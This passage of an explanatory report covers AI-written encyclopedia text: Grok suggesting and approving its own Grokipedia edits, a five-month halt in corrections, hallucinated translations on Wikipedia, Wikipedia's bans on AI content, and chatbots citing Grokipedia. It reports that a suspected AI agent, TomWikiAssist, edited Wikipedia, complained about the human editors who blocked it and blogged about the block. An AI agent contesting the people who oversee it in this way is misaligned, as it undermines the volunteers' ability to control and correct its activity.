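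By early 2026, Grok was also submitting more than three quarters of the suggested edits, according to Tow Center data reported in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. The rejections could look like editorial judgment. For example, Grok proposed adding a quarrel with a television host to the article on the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then rejected the suggestion as too trivial.

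Grok both suggests edits to Grokipedia and reviews them, so the review isn't an independent check, even though it rejects a large share of suggestions. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Elon Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. The latest batch of files, released the day before, mentioned him several times.

Persistent people could get errors in Grokipedia corrected. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) recounts how, days after his first post, Savage tried an experiment that a reader had proposed, and Grok removed most of the false claims from his entry. He had to know that the entry existed, recognise the errors, and work out how to persuade a chatbot. False claims on Wikipedia can also go unnoticed, and the invented "Bicholim conflict" stayed there for five years. But any reader who notices one can fix it directly,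 and the article's history shows who changed what.

### The halt of April 2026

Decisions on suggested edits stopped around 24 April 2026. When DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks, they first wondered whether Grok was skipping suggestions about sensitive subjects. They tested this by suggesting an uncontroversial update, that the rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other readers had already suggested the same update, and none of the requests received a decision.

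The researchers then looked for popular articles by typing the 10,000 most common words from Grokipedia's titles into its search box, which suggests the most-viewed matches. They found more than 300,000 pages, of which 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, for a total of 225,496 suggestions. Grok had not accepted or rejected any of them in the previous three months. Wayback Machine copies of about 480 pages also showed no change to the text after 24 April, so the freeze was not limited to the visible edit queue.

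When the findings were published on 5 August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People had been sending in about 216 a week since April, which would account for only about 3,000 of them. Most of the backlog therefore probably predated the halt, unless the two figures cover different sets of pages.

DiResta and Robertson argue that junk submissions didn't cause the halt, because 97% of all suggestions were tagged as factual updates and Grok had approved 76.5% of those before April. The tag is weak evidence, since a vandal's suggestion could have it too. Their timeline is more convincing, because Grok's own suggestions, which made up 57.8% of the total, had tapered off between March and mid-April, before readers' requests got stuck. This looks more like a decision or a fault inside xAI than the result of too many outside submissions. The company gave no public explanation.

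The record of past corrections had also become unreliable. Each suggestion refers to a highlighted passage, and many of those passages disappeared when xAI apparently rewrote much of the site on 14 March. Accepted suggestions then appeared in the log as "rejected". On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits now appear as rejected, although the article still seems to contain the changes. Outsiders therefore can't use the log to calculate how often Grok corrects errors, or even to tell whether it corrected a particular one. The true sentence about the Nobel ceremony was gone by the time Caulfield looked for it, and there was no history to show why.

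Grokipedia resumed in late September, according to Adair. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report from 30 September, also describes Grok rechecking some articles and processing suggestions again. Adair found the 32 errors after the restart and describes many articles as still out of date.

The five-month gap matters because Grokipedia's readers had no reviewer other than Grok, whereas other Wikipedia editors can carry on if one stops work. Many of the human suggestions also came from a small group. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of them, and one of the thirteen had sent in more than 8,000. A reporter who found invented articles in his entry in May, rather than in January as Savage did, could have reported them the same day but would have waited until at least late September for an answer.

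## How unverified text moves between chatbots, Wikipedia and readers

A false detail in an AI-written article can reach people who never open the article. Suppose a chatbot writes that Ilse Varnholt, the made-up astronomer, studied in Leipzig, and a student pastes the sentence into Wikipedia. A search assistant repeats it with a link to Wikipedia, and a developer trains a new model on the page. When an editor asks the new model where Varnholt studied, it answers "Leipzig", and the editor concludes that the article is right.

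The evidence is good for the early steps of this loop and thin for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's unsupported claim enters a Wikipedia article | Observed many times |
| An assistant cites an AI-written encyclopedia | Observed and counted |
| The assistant repeats a false claim from it | Observed in individual cases |
| A reader believes the claim | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
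| A new model learns the claim in training | Likely to happen, but hard to trace |
| Somebody takes the new model's answer as confirmation | Feared |

People created loops like this long before chatbots. In 2008, an American student added a nickname he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers started using the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as its source, according to a 2014 *New Yorker* report.

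### How AI text gets into Wikipedia

Researchers at Princeton University examined about 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 and estimated that AI had helped to write about 5% of them. Some of these promoted businesses or political interests, while others were on harmless subjects. Wiki Education's figure for new articles by its own participants since 2022 was 6%. Both figures are now old, and they count text that a detector classified as AI-written, so they don't measure how much of it was false.

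The errors are often hard to see from the article alone. *維基百科志工清理AI文章,偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an AI-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real sources in German and French. The sources were off-topic, and the French one was about a different species. An English-speaking reader would probably not have noticed.

AI agents can now add text to Wikipedia without a person pasting it in. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, it also filed a complaint about the human editors who dealt with it, and wrote a blog post about what happened after they blocked it. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that looks for AI-written text, worries that such an agent can cause disruption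 24 hours a day.

### Errors in paid translations

Language models can introduce errors when translating a Wikipedia article, even though the original already contains all the facts. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors found serious errors in work by the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models.

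One draft, about the French La Bourdonnaye family, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu found that the page didn't mention the family. Other translations had swapped sources or added sentences with no source, and the one on the French Senate election of 1879 included paragraphs that cited unrelated material. Lebleu had checked the first few translations on a list instead of looking for bad ones, so the problem was probably not rare, but the sample was too small to give an error rate.

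OKA advertised a job paying $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. A translator who produced 20 articles in 40 hours would have two hours to translate each one and check it against its sources. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that OKA pays translators by the hour and sets no fixed quota, and that some of the worst cases came from people who produced unusually many articles for the time they spent.

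Wikipedia's editors decided not to ban OKA's work. If a translator receives four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification, editors will block them at the next offence. Editors may then delete the translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

OKA also added a check in which a second language model compares each translation with the original. 404 Media objects that using AI to check AI often fails, which is true in general, but this check is easier than most because finding an added sentence or a swapped citation doesn't require knowledge of French politics. The check doesn't test whether the sources support the original French article.

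### Small-language editions

The English Wikipedia has far more people to find such errors than most other editions. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that the Serbian edition has more than 713,000 articles and 11 active administrators, the volunteers who can delete pages and block users. That is about 65,000 articles per administrator, compared with about 17,000 in the English edition, although the number of active English administrators has fallen to a record low of 411.

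Several Wikipedia editions also depended on automatic writing before chatbots existed. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on generating Wikipedia articles, reports that programs produced more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, a single user generated over a million articles, whose quality is disputed. The traditional method fills fixed sentences with entries from a database, such as a town's name and population. It repeats the database's mistakes but doesn't invent facts, so these figures aren't evidence of hallucination.

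A language model can do particular damage in a language it has learned badly. In September 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic Wikipedia, had asked for the edition to be closed. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written most of it, many of them with machine translation. Mistakes in a small language's Wikipedia may also spread further than mistakes in English, because Wikipedia can make up much of the text available for training a model in that language.

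### From a narrow guideline to a ban

The English Wikipedia's editors first made bad AI text easier to remove. In August 2025, they allowed administrators to delete an article without the usual seven-day discussion if it showed clear signs that a model had written it and nobody had reviewed it. A typical sign is a leftover line in which the chatbot offers to rewrite the text.

Wikipedia's editors adopted their first guideline on writing with large language models on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). In the guideline, then only two sentences long, they wrote that the models can be useful but "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". An editor could still paste five AI-written paragraphs into an existing article without breaking this rule.

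Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that many editors saw the guideline as a placeholder. A longer replacement failed to pass, although the discussion showed support for something similar. Lebleu, who proposed the version that passed, told 404 Media in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* that complaints about AI text had kept increasing in the meantime and that editors "were being overwhelmed".

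The ban of 20 March 2026 prohibits using a language model to "generate or rewrite article content" in both new and existing articles. It has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, as long as they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they follow separate guidance on translation.

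Reports of the decision are consistent but differ in detail. 404 Media gives a vote of 40 to 2, and Adair describes overwhelming support among more than 40 editors. Bluerasberry and colleagues give no count but call the consensus "SNOW-like", Wikipedia slang for a result so one-sided that more discussion would be pointless. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to settle such questions by the strength of the arguments, not by counting votes. Going by the tally, a very small group took part in a decision that affects the whole site.

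The German edition had already held a much larger and closer vote, which ended on 15 February 2026. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports a result of 208 to 108, or 65.8% in favour, just short of the two-thirds majority that several opponents thought such a rule should need. The table compares the two sets of rules, including some guidance from outside the English ban.

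| | English Wikipedia | German Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written article text | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI-written comments in discussions | Strongly discouraged, and editors may hide obvious cases | Prohibited |
| Corrections to an editor's own text | Basic copyedits | Spelling and grammar |
| AI-assisted translation | Allowed with checking | Allowed with full checking |
| AI-assisted research | Allowed | Allowed if a person evaluates what it finds |
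| AI-written works as sources | Not acceptable unless a reliable publisher has checked them | Not acceptable if recognisably AI-written |

Other editions have followed. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May that also exempts proofreading and translation.

Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which is advice rather than policy, gives a strict interpretation of English Wikipedia's ban. Splitting an overlong sentence counts as basic copyediting, but substantially rephrasing it counts as rewriting and is prohibited. Editors who are reasonably certain that a model wrote a passage can remove it without first finding a false claim, and anyone who wants to restore it must show that it meets Wikipedia's standards. This shifts the work of checking from the volunteer who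 finds the text to the person who added it.

### Arguments against the ban

Opponents' most practical objection is that editors can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *WETBench* (2025) tested eight detectors on more than 100,000 human and AI-written texts, based on real Wikipedia editing tasks in three languages. Detectors trained on labelled examples were right 78% of the time on average, compared with 58% for those without such training.

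Suppose a detector with 78% accuracy on both kinds of text checks 1,000 new articles, 50 of them AI-written. It would flag 39 of the AI-written articles but also 209 of the human-written ones, so only 16% of its flags would be right. Better detectors exist. Pangram, which Wiki Education uses, flagged almost no student work from before ChatGPT, but nobody knows how much AI text it misses, especially after a person or another program has reworded it.

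The ban partly addresses this problem by requiring editors to have more evidence than writing style before they impose sanctions. They should also consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies. In Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*, Australian administrator Alex Lum says that people often cite dashes as a sign of AI, although Wikipedia's own style calls for them.

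False accusations still seem to happen. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article, and calls the attempt to clear their name "bruising". The account gives only one side of an unresolved dispute, but it is an example of the endless arguments that opponents of the German rule predicted.

A ban may also lead editors to lie about using a chatbot, because admitting it gives others a reason to delete the work and a lie may go undetected. Technical measures can be evaded too. Since September 2026, the English Wikipedia has warned users who paste text containing hidden data from the major chatbots, but anyone can remove that data before pasting.

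I think the strongest objection to the ban is that it depends on where text came from rather than whether it is right. WikiCrow's gene articles had better citation support than Wikipedia's own in a blind test, yet an editor could not add them under the present rule. A more flexible rule could admit text from systems that pass such a test. But volunteers would have to run and repeat the tests, and most people who paste AI text use an ordinary chatbot, not a system built around full scientific papers.

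The ban still allows many useful tasks. Editors can use a model to find repeated passages, spot conflicts between an article and its summary box, or suggest missing topics. CLAIRE, which finds contradictions between Wikipedia pages, would be acceptable as long as a person wrote the corrections. Cautious newcomers might avoid even these uses after reading that Wikipedia "bans AI", and the resulting loss is hard to measure.

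Supporters of the rule don't think better models will make the problem disappear. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Some editors want to go further, and one told Adair that the rule isn't strict enough.

### Wiki Education's interventions

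In mid-2025, after reviewing 178 flagged articles, Wiki Education began telling its participants never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia. Its staff run participants' edits through Pangram, and anyone whose text is flagged gets an automatic email. If the text is in a live article, staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the source paragraph that each claim summarises. The text can return only if the participant can do this.

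Pangram flagged the largest share of content by students in the programme in spring 2025. The share fell after the interventions started that autumn and is now just above 10%. Most of the flagged text is in practice pages and drafts, so a smaller share reaches readers.

The timing suggests the interventions worked, but there was no comparison group of students who didn't receive them. Some students may have learned to disguise AI text, and text from newer models may be harder to detect. Wiki Education doesn't report how many of the remaining flagged passages fail verification, which would be a better measure of success than the number of flags.

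Its rule also differs from the English Wikipedia's because it lets a student keep a flagged text if they can match every sentence to a source, although this takes much more work than deleting the text. In a new exercise, students will try to verify passages that Pangram flagged in earlier students' work, to see how often the cited source doesn't contain the claim.

### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

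In January 2026, the *Guardian* put more than a dozen questions to GPT-5.2, then the latest ChatGPT model, and its answers cited Grokipedia nine times. Ammon News' reprint of the story, *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, lists questions about salaries in Iran's Basij militia, the ownership of an Iranian foundation, and the life of Richard Evans, the historian who had found errors in Grokipedia. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia for details about Evans that the newspaper had already shown to be wrong. Journalists chose the questions, so the nine citations don't show how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia in general. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content had also appeared in answers from Anthropic's Claude.

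Companies that track AI answers for marketers have much larger samples. Storyboard18 summarises figures they gave to The Verge in early 2026. One of them, Ahrefs, examined ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts. Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 of those answers, or 1.9%, and the English Wikipedia in about 2.9 million, or 21%. Another, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia received only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations on a given day.

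The two estimates measure different things, since an answer can contain several citations. That alone can't explain the gap, because the average answer would need to contain about 100 citations or more. The prompts probably differed too. A set with many factual questions would produce citations to an encyclopedia much more often than everyday conversations do. The 1.9% is best treated as a figure for Ahrefs's prompts, not for ChatGPT as a whole.

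Ahrefs also found Grokipedia in about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft Copilot, 567 of the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results, and two from Perplexity. These counts can't be used to rank the products without knowing how many prompts each product was given. But two is so few that Perplexity may have been filtering the site out or ranking it very low.

Storyboard18 reports that assistants tended to use Grokipedia for niche or very specific facts. Models are most likely to invent facts on such subjects, and readers are least likely to find a second source. AI Overviews usually listed Grokipedia beside several other sites, while ChatGPT sometimes listed it among its first sources.

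OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources, applies safety measures, and shows its citations so users can judge them. Perplexity said it focuses on accuracy and source quality. Anthropic declined to comment on the record, Google had not commented, and xAI did not respond.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable for a source that readers can assess, but less so for Grokipedia. A user who follows the link will find the claim in the article, so a test of citation support would count the citation as correct. The article is also labelled as fact-checked. To discover any error, the user would have to follow Grokipedia's own citation, if there is one, and read a third page.

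These counts are also nearly a year old. Since then, the assistants have changed, and Grokipedia has grown, stopped processing corrections for five months, and resumed. An assistant that cited Grokipedia during those five months could have repeated an error that readers had already reported.

### Whether readers have been misled

The Ahrefs count allows a rough estimate of how many false claims AI assistants passed on from Grokipedia. Saeed and Razniewski found that Wikipedia contradicted 1.8% of the Grokipedia claims they checked and neither supported nor contradicted another 19.1%. If each of the 263,000 answers Ahrefs counted took one claim from Grokipedia, and these claims were as accurate as the ones in that sample, about 4,700 answers would contain a claim that Wikipedia contradicts, and about 55,000 would contain one that it either contradicts or doesn't support. The true numbers could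 be higher because the sample consisted of well-known subjects, or lower because an assistant may combine several sources and drop a doubtful claim.

A false claim in an answer may not mislead the user, who may doubt it, look further or forget it. But experiments with human readers suggest that many would not notice the error. In the 2023 audit of search engines, people gave the highest usefulness ratings to the product whose citations supported the fewest sentences, and even specialists paid to check research reports missed about half of the false claims. These participants were judging texts for researchers, though, rather than making decisions of their own.

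Distrust of AI can also mislead people. PolitiFact's fact-checkers initially rejected Grokipedia's true statement about the order of the Nobel ceremony. Readers who assume that AI text is wrong will reject true statements more often as the text becomes more accurate.

Publishers have started to argue in court that invented text harms them and confuses readers. In September 2025, Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in a federal court in New York, alleging that it copied their work and attached their names to text it had made up. If the second allegation is true, the invented text could do readers more harm than an unsigned error, because people often don't check what they think comes from Britannica. However, a company can win a trademark case by showing that confusion is likely, so the lawsuit doesn't measure how many people believed a false claim.

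A fairly simple test could directly measure how many people adopt an error from an assistant and how many open the source it cites. Researchers would ask people factual questions, let half of them use an assistant that sometimes cites a faulty article, and ask the same questions again a week later.

### The way back into training data

Developers train nearly all large language models on Wikipedia, so some AI-written sentences have very probably entered training data through it. Information Age quotes Lum's warning that using AI to write articles "risks creating a feedback loop of AI making something up". *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Lebleu gives protecting a "purely human-written corpus" as one reason for the ban.

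Showing that a model learned one particular error this way is much harder. Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data. Even if they could, two models might produce the same error independently. Leipzig has an old university, so it is a likely guess for an astronomer with a German-sounding name, and a second model might produce it even if the first model's article wasn't in its training data.

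For somebody checking a fact, the two explanations have the same consequence, which is that agreement between AI sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an editor thinks it equally likely that Varnholt did or didn't study in Leipzig. The editor then finds a source that would state this with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The claim is now 90% likely to be true. A second source of the same quality, if it is independent, raises this further:

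> (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 98.8%

If the second source copied the first, it adds no information, and the probability that the claim is correct stays at 90%. An editor who doesn't know about the copying will think the risk of error is about 1% when it is 10%.

The guidance against AI-written sources is meant to prevent this, but it can fail when a newspaper repeats a chatbot's error. Wikipedia's information page on large language models says that misuse of AI has already made some news media worse. If a journalist takes details of Varnholt's education from a chatbot, the resulting article looks like an acceptable source to Wikipedia's editors, just as newspaper articles did for the Brazilian aardvark.

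### When the standard of fact contains AI text

Researchers who use Wikipedia or the web to check AI-written articles face the same difficulty as the editor. Suppose a checker takes 1,000 claims from a model's articles, and Wikipedia supports 700, refutes 10 and leaves 290 unverifiable. Many of the 290 are inventions. If people paste 20 of these into the relevant Wikipedia articles, the next check will find 720 supported claims and 270 unverifiable ones. The model's measured true rate will rise from 70% to 72%, although its articles have not changed.

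The error can also count against a better model. If a chatbot's wrong birth year for Varnholt gets into Wikipedia, a check against Wikipedia will mark a rival model's correct year as refuted and the chatbot's wrong year as correct. Ten such reversals in 1,000 claims would raise the rival's measured false rate from 1% to 2%.

Coverage scores could rise for a similar reason. If a model helped write the reference article, that article will tend to include the facts that models usually select, and other AI-written articles will match it more closely.

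New AI-written articles probably still have a small effect on the English Wikipedia as a whole. The site gains roughly 500 articles a day. If 5% of them are AI-written, that is about 9,000 a year, or 0.13% of the site's seven million articles. AI text added to older articles would increase the share of AI text, though the share of false claims would be smaller. But new and obscure subjects are more exposed than the average suggests, and checkers find the least evidence on Wikipedia for these subjects.

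A copy of Wikipedia from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains almost no chatbot text, but current models have trained on it. To avoid that overlap, Wang and colleagues chose Good Articles created between March and December 2025 for the Wiki Live Challenge, though articles that recent may contain chatbot text. Editors wrote nearly all of them before Wikipedia's first guideline against AI-written articles, and all of them before the wider ban. The review for Good Articles should have removed the worst chatbot text, but reviewers don't have to know the subject, and they can miss an error in a plausible sentence with a real citation.

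Evidence from the open web is more exposed to AI-written text than Wikipedia is, since a search for an obscure subject may return Grokipedia, LLMpedia or a site that copied either of them. Saeed and Razniewski's preference for vetted domains reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because those publishers may use AI too.

Wikipedia has a practical advantage as a standard because it keeps earlier versions of its articles. Tools such as WikiBlame can find the edit that added a sentence. A checker could accept a passage as evidence if it predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For newer passages, the checker could open the cited source and confirm that it contains the claim. This would be too slow for every claim in a large study, but a researcher could check a random sample of the supported claims and estimate how many rest on AI text.
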